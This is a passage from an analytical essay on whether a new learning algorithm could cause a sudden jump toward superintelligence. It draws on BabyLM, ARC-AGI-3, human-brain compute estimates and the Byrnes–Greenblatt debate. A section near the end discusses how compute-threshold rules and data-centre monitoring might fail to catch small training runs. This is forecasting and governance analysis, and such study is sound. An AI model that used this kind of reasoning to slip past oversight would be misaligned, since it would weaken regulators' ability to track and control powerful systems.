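The Transformer is the strongest candidate for a jump. The fairest comparison is with the best earlier system, so Google's 2016 translation network is a better baseline than a plain LSTM. The Transformer came a year later and was 9 times as efficient. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, a 9-fold gain takes a little over two years, so the Transformer was about 15 months ahead of the trend. At the slower rate measured for image recognition, it was a little over three years ahead.

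The 77-fold gain over a plain LSTM is no faster than the trend. It equals more than four years of progress at the faster rate, but Gundlach and colleagues used a generic LSTM design that was already available in 2012, so the gain should be spread over five years. The trend is also poorly known. Ho and colleagues found noticeably slower progress before 2017 than after it, and their estimate for non-Transformer models alone was too noisy to use.

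The other innovations were smaller, and none came close to ten years of progress. At the same rate, the corrected scaling laws were equal to about 16 months of progress by 2023. A 20-fold gain from mixtures of experts would equal three years, but developers improved these designs over several years. The 10-fold gain from early reasoning models equals about one year at Epoch AI's best guess for the recent rate of progress. GoogLeNet, the largest step in image recognition after AlexNet, was less than a year ahead.

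If developers had scaled LSTMs up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP anyway and the Transformer had appeared only in 2023, the 352-fold gain would have arrived all at once. At Ho and colleagues' rate, that gain equals about six years of progress, but their rate includes gains from the Transformer. At the pace of the smaller innovations, 2.6-fold over six years, it would have equalled about 37 years. That figure is too high because better data would have made the real trend faster, but it gives a rough idea of how large the jump that Branwen described could have been.

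Forethought gives a reason to doubt that a better method could go unnoticed for long, which is that its advantage becomes more obvious as training runs grow. In 2026, even a badly built Transformer would be an obvious improvement on an LSTM, perhaps 100-fold instead of the 1,000-fold of a well-built one. Gundlach and colleagues, however, warn that some methods may do worse than existing ones at small scale and better only at a scale where few people can afford to experiment. The record since 2012 can't rule out such methods, because researchers mostly found the ones that already looked good in the experiments they could afford.

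## Human learning as evidence of room for better algorithms

The measurements of past innovations compare one kind of neural network with another, so they are little help in judging methods that nobody has tried. People are a comparison from outside deep learning, and they seem to be more sample-efficient than AI systems. That is, they seem to need much less data or experience to reach a given skill, such as talking, playing an unfamiliar game or doing research. If that is because people have a better way of learning, then much better learning methods exist, which is the first premise of the case for a jump.

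### Words, games and computation

Children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, or about 15,000 a day for 18 years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. Current models read trillions of words in their initial training, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), which is at least 10,000 times as many as a child needs.

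Games once showed a similar gap. In 2015, DeepMind's program DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It needed about 200 million frames for each game, or 38 days of continuous play, while the professional tester DeepMind compared it with had practised each one for about two hours. Researchers later began testing programs on 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. With that much data, EfficientZero, published in 2021 by a group at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, reached a median of 109 per cent of the human level across 26 games. It built on a DeepMind program that learned a model of each game and planned with it, and added several changes that let it learn more from each frame. Researchers therefore closed a 500-fold gap in data in six years while still using deep learning.

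The human figure is also less impressive than it looks, because players already know about ladders, keys and falling. When Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley (2018) redrew a simple game so that nothing in it looked familiar, the time people took to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty.

The comparison of computation is much less certain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP a second would more likely than not be enough. Estimates based on how neurons work ran from about 10^13 to 10^17. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so 10^15 FLOP a second gives 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime of learning, and the full range gives 10^22 to 10^26. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used the 10^24 figure that same year as one basis for estimating when advanced AI might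 arrive.

The largest training runs of 2025 used 10^26 FLOP. This is about a hundred times the computation of a human life on the central estimate, ten thousand times on the low estimate, and about the same on the high estimate.

The gap between humans and AI models is larger in data than in computation because the brain seems to use more computation on each data point. If a person takes in one data point a second for 30 years, as Forethought assumes, the brain uses about 10^15 FLOP on each. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on ten trillion tokens uses about 10^13 per token. A developer could match part of the human advantage in data efficiency by using more computation on each token. That would help if text ran short, but it wouldn't reduce the computation needed for training, which is the quantity used in takeoff models.

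### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, an annual competition that started in 2023, tests how well language models learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants choose their own methods but can train on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers supply a collection of text that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and an encyclopedia in simple English.

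In 2025 the organisers also capped the total number of words a model could train on, counting repeats, at a billion for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small. The reasons given in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) are that models in 2024 had improved with more passes over the text, which favoured teams with more computing power, and that no child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times.

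The organisers used the previous year's winning design, GPT-BERT, as a strong baseline. After a year of work, 15 participants submitted 32 models to the 2025 competition. With 10 million words, the best entry scored 58.3 on the language tasks, one point above the best baseline. With 100 million words, the best entry scored 58.4, below the best baseline's 63.0. Some entries did better on a separate measure of how closely models resemble human learners. The most popular idea was to present the text in a helpful order, as a school curriculum does, but the entries that did best had changed the architecture or the training objective instead. Using more computation didn't reliably help.

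How close these models come to people depends on the skill. Some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on a test that asks a model to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. On tests of understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another, they fell short of both Llama and people. A workshop paper that Charpentier and colleagues singled out for an award found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at understanding what a speaker implies.

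The small models also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the input without changing their parameters. The organisers had hoped to test models this way, but the ability did not emerge reliably from so little text. Earlier research found that the internal mechanism behind it forms only after a network has trained on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times what a child hears.

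For 2026 the organisers added a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. They dropped two tracks, one for models that learn from images as well as text and one for models that learn from a larger model's feedback. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) explains that few people entered the dropped tracks, that no model trained with images had beaten the baselines, and that none trained with feedback had beaten the Strict entries.

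On 8 September 2026, the best public score for 10 million words was 42.25, and the best from any other team was 41.80. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University, produced the leading model. The last improvement, from 42.02 to 42.25, came from hiding more of the nearby words, which made the model use information from earlier in the passage, while keeping its predictions on ordinary text steady. This account is the team's own, and the leaderboard doesn't decide the awards. The score can't be compared with those from 2025 because the organisers now average nine tests with equal weight.

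Scores on individual tests show how much the ten models that Yang and colleagues compare failed to learn. The models scored 67 to 73 on grammar and 36 to 41 on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5. They scored 17 to 29 on keeping track of objects that someone moves between boxes. That test offered five possible answers in 2025, so guessing would score about 20.

Four rounds of BabyLM are only weak evidence that a large gain in data efficiency is hard to find, because only small groups take part and their models are tiny. The 2025 baseline for the larger track had about 120 million parameters, roughly a millionth of the number of connections between neurons in a human brain. If learning from little data requires a very large network, participants could not have discovered that with models this small.

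### Learning an unfamiliar game

BabyLM tests learning from scratch, while ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the foundation ARC Prize, tests how quickly an already trained system learns something new. Its games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The benchmark measures whether the player succeeds and how many actions this takes. People can solve all of the games. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among those who completed a level.

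ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on how the tester connects the model to the game. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the history once it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

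| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% Standard, 99.9% Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state the set-up. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says published scores can come from either set-up. The GPT-6 score in *Results*, 99.95 per cent, is close to the score from the Provider Adapter run, so the November scores may well be from that set-up too. If so, they should be compared with Astra's 99.9 per cent, not its 62.7.

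With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. Astra's parameters presumably stayed fixed during the games, so whatever it learned about a game went into its notes and reasoning.

This weakens one common argument from human learning, that deep learning needs vast experience for every new skill. Astra needed less experience of these games than people did. But it had first gone through a training run far longer than any person's education, and people also came to the games with years of experience, as Dubey's redrawn game showed. The remaining gap is in how much experience the whole course of learning takes, from a blank network to a capable one.

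The result is also limited to small games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The action counts also leave out the thinking between actions. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for the full set of games, while people received roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Electricity equal to the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

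### From brains to better algorithms

Human learning is an existence proof of an efficient learning algorithm. People become experts with perhaps 10^24 FLOP and a few hundred million words. The brain is a physical system, and as far as anyone knows, a computer could carry out whatever computation lets it learn. If today's methods need more computation and data to produce an expert, then a better method exists, even if nobody understands how the brain works.

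One objection is that evolution did most of the training, through hundreds of millions of years of selection before a person is born, so a fair comparison would include evolution's computation in the human total. Cotra estimated that all nervous systems since the first neurons have performed about 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^15 times the computation used in the largest training runs.

The usual reply is that the human genome is too small to store the results. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. Forethought puts the limit for the brain's learning algorithm at about a billion bits. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated that listing the target of each of the brain's 10^14 connections would take about 37 bits per connection, or 3.7 × 10^15 bits in total, about 600,000 times what the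 genome can hold. A language model with 500 billion parameters at 8 bits each would be almost 700 times too big. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a trained network.

Zador himself instead argued that the genome stores compact rules for growing a brain that already does useful things and learns the rest quickly, as many animals can walk, hunt or hide almost from birth. A gigabyte is plenty for a good initial wiring plan, a set of drives that direct a child's attention, and an excellent learning rule. The small genome is therefore evidence against the claim that evolution supplied the knowledge, but not against the claim that it supplied the learner. Proponents of a successor to deep learning can accept the second claim, since they think someone could find a better learner. But finding one may take a lot of compute. Engineers can plan, so they should need far less than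 10^41 FLOP, but nobody knows how much less.

Children also take in much more than words. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so at that rate one eye has delivered about 7 × 10^13 bytes, as much raw data as ten trillion words of text. By this count, a child has plenty of data to learn from.

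Most of that stream is repetitive, though, and children born blind learn to talk with at most modest delays. BabyLM offers weak direct evidence. Adding images to the text has not helped any entrant beat the baselines, but the track drew only one submission in 2025, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image data they provided held entrants back. Sight probably helps people learn about objects and causes, and it may explain part of the gap in physical common sense, but it seems unlikely to explain a 10,000-fold gap in learning grammar and meaning.

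Comparing a language model with one person is also unfair because the model knows medicine, law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Suppose it holds as much knowledge as a thousand experts. A thousand lifetimes of learning take 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as the largest training runs of 2025, so the model would have learned with less computation than the experts did. The strength of this argument depends on whether broad recall is worth as much as an expert's grasp of one field, which no one knows how to measure.

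BabyLM removes the difference in breadth by limiting models to about as many words as a child encounters. These models have no chance to learn law or chemistry, yet they still lag behind children. The breadth objection therefore seems strong against the gap in computation, where the numbers were already close, but weak against the gap in data.

The remaining objection is that an algorithm that suits the brain could run terribly on today's chips. Connections in the brain both store information and process it, while a chip spends much of its time and energy moving numbers between memory and processor. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 connections would take 100 terabytes, the memory of several hundred of today's AI chips. But Forethought notes that a computer, unlike a brain, can reuse the same weights in many places, as Transformers do, and can adjust every weight in a network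 at once in response to an error, whereas a connection in the brain responds only to its surroundings. The best algorithm for chips probably isn't the brain's, so a FLOP estimate for the brain is a loose guide to what that algorithm would need.

Despite these objections, the case for a much more data-efficient learner still looks good. The case for a learner that needs much less compute is weaker, because it depends on an estimate of the brain's compute that is uncertain by four orders of magnitude.

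### The distance to effective limits

Forethought used the comparison with human learning to set the ceiling on software progress in its takeoff model. It assumed that developers will use 10^28 FLOP to train the first AI able to automate AI research, and that this AI will perform as well as a human expert using the same amount of computation. Human learning takes 10^24 FLOP, so training the AI would be four orders of magnitude less efficient. Forethought widened this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty on both sides.

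Uncertainty about the brain alone would give the same range of two to six orders of magnitude, and the figure of 10^28 FLOP for the training run is a guess that Forethought calls "very toy". If 10^27 FLOP were enough, the central estimate of the gap would be three orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues had earlier assumed 10^29 FLOP and arrived at five. The two estimates share an author and use the same figure for the brain, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

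A discovery that closed a gap of four orders of magnitude at once would be a clear discontinuity. At Forethought's six-month doubling time, it would equal six to seven years of algorithmic progress. At the pace of the first doubling after full automation, it would equal only about ten months.

Forethought then asked how far human learning is from the best possible and multiplied its guesses together.

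| Possible gain beyond human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More experience for a learner of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

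These multiply to about 7,000 at the low end and 9 × 10^13 at the high end, or 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought thought the high end was extreme and worried about double counting, so it lowered the 14 to 10. For example, choosing relevant material is part of having better material, and a learning rule that adjusts all weights at once could count both as a better algorithm and as an escape from physical constraints. Overlap would lower the bottom of the range too, but Forethought left that at 4. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for catching up with people gives the total of 6 to 16.

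The factor for more experience has by far the widest range, and it rests on the scaling law that DeepMind found for language models in 2022. DeepMind's estimate of the error was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training data. The middle term shrinks as the network grows and the last one as it gets more data. Developers get the most from their computation with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. Forethought counts 10^14 parameters for the brain, one for each connection, and 10^9 data points, so the brain has far too little data for its size. The middle term is then only 0.007 and the last is 1.24. A better balanced network could reach the same error with much less computation, and a calculation by the economist Tamay Besiroglu put the saving at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

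That balanced network would need about 330 million parameters and 6.6 billion tokens to reach the same error under the formula, at 20 tokens per parameter. The biggest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, several times as many. People do rather better than GPT-2, so the formula evidently doesn't describe the brain. The brain may still have too little data for its size, which Forethought thinks is "very plausible" because animals can't live for thousands of years to keep learning. But the size of the saving is unknown.

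Much of the estimated room also has little to do with new learning algorithms. The gains from training on more data, more relevant data and better data multiply to a factor of between 90 and 300,000,000. The other four factors multiply to between 81 and 300,000. At the optimistic end, most of the improvement over human learning would come from data, which AI systems could improve gradually by writing and selecting training material.

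Forethought intends these figures to describe room for better performance from the same computation. They don't imply that a human-level system could be trained with ten orders of magnitude less computation than a brain uses, which would be 10^14 FLOP, an amount a single AI chip performs in under a second. Forethought notes that gains on this scale would far exceed any on record, since the largest improvement Epoch has measured is two orders of magnitude in about three years. Forethought also says that a few of the factors could be larger than its upper guesses.

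### One algorithm or many

Even if we could measure the gap reliably, we wouldn't know how many discoveries it would take to close it. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, a single discovery could close it in one jump, or ten discoveries could close it in smaller steps, each an improvement of about 2.5 times.

The size of the genome is consistent with either a simple learning algorithm or Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many modest improvements. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, enough for thousands of separate mechanisms and far more than the code that trains a language model. Some researchers think that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs one fairly simple learning algorithm. If so, most of those bits do something else. Progress on Atari games supports Hanson's view, because programs caught up with people at two hours of practice through changes that accumulated over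 six years.

The existence of brains also doesn't mean the algorithm is easy to find. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and neuroscientists have studied brains for more than a century without extracting a learning algorithm that competes with deep learning. AI researchers have long known that children learn from little data, and a company that could train a leading model on a thousandth of the text would save a great deal of money. Nobody has done so, which is modest evidence that the method is hard to find. The evidence would be stronger if more people had been looking, but most of the industry's effort has gone into training larger versions of what already works, and some companies have made data efficiency their main goal only recently.

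## Byrnes's argument for a simple undiscovered algorithm

Children may learn so much from so little data because the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. Steven Byrnes, a physicist at the Astera Institute who studies the brain for AI safety research, bases a forecast on this idea in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a small group to find an algorithm like the brain's and use it to train an AI with very little hardware. He thinks the method would produce superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in practically every field, within about two years of first looking important. He acknowledges that most AI safety researchers consider this extremely unlikely or already refuted.

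### One algorithm in the cortex

Byrnes argues that at least one algorithm can master new fields by itself, because human brains do. Humans have built billion-dollar companies and gone to the Moon without a more intelligent being correcting their mistakes. About 8 billion people now share basically one brain design, which also produced farming, science and computers, though these have little to do with the problems it evolved to solve. People can learn industrial design without anyone redesigning their brains.

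Byrnes thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns to see, speak or plan depending on its input. He calls this a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Dozens of theories describe what the six layers do, but they contradict each other, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes concludes that the algorithm is still undiscovered, because researchers could turn a correct theory into a program that does what a cortex does, and no such program exists.

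One commenter objected that even a correct theory would produce nothing impressive without the right upbringing, since a human brain needs 5 to 15 years of training. Byrnes accepted the point and changed his wording, but he expects the training environment to be the easy part. He guesses that existing game-like environments and free access to the internet would be enough.

Neuroscientists take the idea of a uniform cortex seriously, but it is disputed. Vernon Mountcastle proposed it in 1978, arguing that all parts of the cortex perform the same basic operation on different inputs. The best-known evidence for it was reported in 2000 by Mriganka Sur's group at MIT, which had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to the orientation of lines, and the animals behaved as if they could see with them.

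However, the rewired area was less orderly than a normal visual cortex, which suggests that some specialisation is inborn. Regions of the cortex also differ in structure. Motor areas barely have a distinct fourth layer, and the main visual area in primates has at least twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as most others. In 2014, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in *Science* that the cortex may use many different elementary computations instead of one. A single learning rule with different settings in each region would fit most of this evidence, but researchers would then have to find the settings as well as the rule.

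Even if the whole cortex runs roughly one algorithm, that algorithm might not be what AI is missing. A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, thinks the cortex and the Transformer do roughly the same thing, building a predictive model of the world. On this view, language models lack an equivalent of the deeper structures, which developers could add to an existing model. Byrnes considers the cortex the essential part. He thinks AI researchers already know the useful tricks from the rest of the brain, such as learning from errors in predicted reward.

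### Why nobody has found it yet

Christiano's rule about crowded fields suggests that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare. He offers Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions, and points out that no one has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. Many elegant proofs took a lot of work to find, so a hard problem can still have a short solution.

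Another commenter gave a more specific reason why the discovery might come soon. Training with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030, so many more people will be able to run experiments with that much computation. But a different commenter saw no compelling reason to expect the discovery within ten years if language models stall, given how long neuroscientists have searched. Byrnes's estimate is "probably 5 to 25 years", which he presents as little more than a guess.

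### Why relevance would come late

According to Byrnes, language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but stops working near the edge of what people know. He thinks people learn differently, in that someone who hears a sentence they don't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to produce the same sentence in the same context.

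Byrnes's example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created after schools brought them together, although nobody had taught them a language with a full grammar. He doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical language would invent one. A commenter cited a 2017 experiment in which simulated agents that had to cooperate developed symbols with consistent meanings. Byrnes replied that these agents were not language models and did not learn by imitation. This answers the objection to his claim about imitation, but the experiment still shows that neural networks can invent a simple code when they learn another way.

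A system that learns without this kind of imitation would have to develop human-level ability on its own, and for a long time it would do everything worse than a language model. Byrnes says it would become clearly relevant only when it did something impressive that language models can't, which would require language and real intellectual work. He can't think of any obstacle that would stop it from reaching superintelligence after it had got that far.

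He thinks improvement would be easy after that. Developers could add more simulated neurons, run the system faster, copy it and combine what the copies learn. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be much more useful once someone understood the main idea.

His estimates are as follows.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware for a human-level system, including training | About one consumer graphics card |
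| Training computation | 1,000 times less than GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Training time with more hardware, such as ten data-centre chips | Perhaps a couple of weeks |
| Research needed between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |

Most of these numbers are consistent with each other. Ten data-centre chips at about 10^15 FLOP a second each would perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP in a little over three weeks, and 15 people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. But a single graphics card at about 10^14 FLOP a second would need six years, whereas Byrnes says training on one card might take "many months", so he may expect training to need less computation than this.

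The training estimate is also near the bottom of the range of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a human lifetime, and is a fiftieth of the central figure. Byrnes bases it on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends in an earlier essay. One commenter objected that a gaming card has too little memory. Even if a program needed only a trillion parameters, a hundredth of the number of connections in the brain, and each took only two bits, they would fill 250 gigabytes, and a top gaming card has 32. The objection assumes that the number of parameters a program needs is within a factor of a hundred of the number of connections in the brain, and nobody knows whether that is true.

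Byrnes's forecast differs most from others in its estimate of research time. By his account, *AI 2027* predicts that crossing the same gap will take millions of person-years, over 30,000 times his upper figure. It still predicts a fast takeoff, because huge numbers of automated researchers do the work. Byrnes thinks a single training run might take the new method from irrelevant to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. Developers could choose to go slowly, but he expects this to add months at most.

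### A jump without self-improvement

Byrnes explains the difference using a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In scenarios like *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AIs doing research make optimisation power rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so a few people working at an ordinary pace would be enough for rapid progress. In Forethought's equations, research input R could stay constant while software S rose sharply.

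Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky, who emphasises how much better than humans AI could become at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI that good at research would already be as good at everything else, because the same general ability produces both. Self-improvement could then speed up the last part of the process, but most of the jump in ability would already have happened.

Byrnes also doubts that language-model agents will make the discovery. He expects them to help as search engines and programming libraries do, without becoming independent researchers. A commenter suggested that language models trained by trial and error might stumble on the core algorithm, as evolution did. Byrnes answered that people had designed every large-scale learning algorithm so far, by running small experiments and puzzling over the results, and that blind search had set a few details at most. This is a fair objection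 to blind search, but not to an agent that runs experiments and interprets them as a human researcher would. Byrnes can exclude such agents only by assuming that language models can't do that kind of research.

Byrnes adds that he may not care who finds the algorithm, since he worries about the period afterwards. But who finds it affects the size of the jump, because a discovery equals fewer months of progress once AI agents have sped up ordinary research.

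### Greenblatt's slower takeoff

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote the longest reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that a new paradigm may come, but thinks it would probably arrive in a weaker form first. Developers would combine this early version with language models, which would blend it into existing trends, and run it on as much hardware as they could get. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

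Byrnes also argues that a simple core algorithm can still take a lot of work to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's models took years. For a brain-like system, the slow step might be improving efficiency. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time even after researchers understood the principle.

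Byrnes replied that his view allows a crude version to come first, but only by 0 to 30 person-years. He thinks the system won't do anything that language models can't until nearly everything is in place. He also doubts that adding imitation would help, because a brain module that made a person repeat whatever they heard in the same context would probably hinder their learning. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from imitation, and that an AI could benefit more from it because it can read far more than a person.

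Another commenter argued that because evolution keeps a change only if it is useful by itself, the brain's algorithm should consist of steps that each help a little. If there were twenty steps, researchers might get an unimpressive but general AI from the first few and need a long time to find the rest. A different commenter pointed out that people who copy a finished design may not get the parts in the order they were added. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

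The evolutionary argument seems to be good evidence that useful intermediate systems are possible, but weaker evidence that researchers will build them along the way. Greenblatt's point about combining methods is stronger, because companies would have a large financial incentive to try it.

Byrnes's claim also becomes easier to satisfy as language models improve, because he counts a new method as relevant only when it does something they can't. If they were already nearly as good as the best human researchers, a new method would have to be close to superhuman to count, which would make his 30 person-years from relevance to superintelligence more plausible. But the new method would then be only slightly ahead of the best existing AI, so the jump in capability would be smaller.

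Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 data-centre chips goes from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. He also considered a smaller jump, a sudden gain worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute. He put the chance of this at about 10 per cent before AI fully automates AI research, and about 20 per cent at any point before extremely capable superintelligence.

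### What AlphaZero shows about passing human level

Byrnes compares his future system to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far above any human takes very little more. However, AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, had beaten one of the world's best players before AlphaZero was developed, and Go and chess programs had spent many years within the human range before that.

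Greenblatt used the training curve of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, to estimate how much more computation a system needs to pass through that range. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. Its skill rose by about 1.9 standard deviations of human skill while its total computation rose less than threefold (one standard deviation above the average is better than about 84 per cent of people). He warns that one run can make progress look too fast, because the final version used a larger network and apparently needed more computation to reach the same levels.

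He therefore estimated a gain of two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. Going from a skilled player to one far better than any human, an improvement of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take about 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times as much computation.

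These numbers matter less if Byrnes is right about hardware. If training starts at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a 300-fold increase brings it to 6 × 10^24, less than GPT-4 used, so a large company could skip the intermediate stages in one run. The slower rate requires a 40,000-fold increase, to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is somewhat more than the largest runs of 2025. If training started at 10^25 FLOP instead, the slower rate would require 4 × 10^29, and progress through the human range would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms.

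Go's fixed rules and clear winners also make it unusually easy to learn this way. Mathematics with machine-checked proofs comes fairly close, but most research doesn't.

### Whether language models get there first

Byrnes's forecast will be wrong if language models reach superintelligence before anyone finds a different algorithm. In 2025 he predicted that no amount of data, trial-and-error training or supporting software would get them there, but he stated this as a belief and gave no argument for it. Greenblatt thought that if AI research was fully automated before 2035, there was about a 65 per cent chance that language models would essentially have scaled to that point. He put the chance that scaling them would lead to superintelligence at perhaps 30 per cent.

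By February 2026, coding agents could do hours of programming work with little supervision. Byrnes, who hadn't installed one, told an interviewer impressed by them that if he had made a firm prediction about language models, he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do. He also withdrew the word "plateau", since the models were clearly still improving. But he expected them to remain worse than people at working for months or years to build new ideas on top of other new ideas.

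Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. He doubts they would produce anything like the growth of human science, because their parameters would stay fixed and they would have to keep their discoveries in the limited text that a model can read at once. He also thinks trial-and-error training adds less than it seems to. He cites research in which models trained this way rarely found an answer that the original model would not have found within a thousand attempts, though he notes that researchers outside the leading companies may not know the best methods.

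Developers could instead train each new model on what millions of copies of the old one had learned. Byrnes expects mistakes to build up, because a model that trains on its own wrong conclusions will make more of them. A commenter replied that this is mainly a problem with unchecked output, and that the training data would contain new information if the copies ran experiments and reviewed each other's work. The reply seems right for fields where tests are inexpensive and give clear results, and weaker where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

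GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people did, presumably without changing its parameters, which is some evidence against Byrnes. But the games are short, and his claim is about knowledge that accumulates over months. A better test would be whether agents can spend a year developing a new research field and keep building on their own results.

In July 2026, Byrnes added a note to the original post linking to his analysis of algorithmic progress in language models. He says that to the extent language models progressed through a long series of improvements, they did so because they depend on enormous amounts of data and computation. A brain-like system would not share that dependence, so he still expects it to improve quickly.

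### Rules based on large data centres

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on the size of training runs, because governments can find large data centres more easily than they can inspect research. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The system Byrnes describes would use about 500 times less. Once the method was known, he estimates, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and ten data-centre chips would be almost impossible to track. He thinks that knowing where the giant data centres are and what they run would help governments only slightly.

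The research that worries Byrnes consists of small, openly published experiments, which he considers hopeless to regulate. He also thinks campaigns against large language models could backfire, because researchers trying to replace them can present their own work as the safer alternative.

If Greenblatt is right, monitoring would be more useful, because the first version able to automate much of AI research would run on a very large cluster, where inspectors could find it. Governments would then have more than a year to act before better algorithms made it possible to train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

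## Automated search for architectures and learning algorithms

For about ten years, researchers, many of them at Google, have used programs to search for better architectures and learning rules. Some of these programs relied on little more than random changes and a lot of computation, so their results test Byrnes's view that people design the learning algorithms and blind search sets at most the details.

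### How a search works

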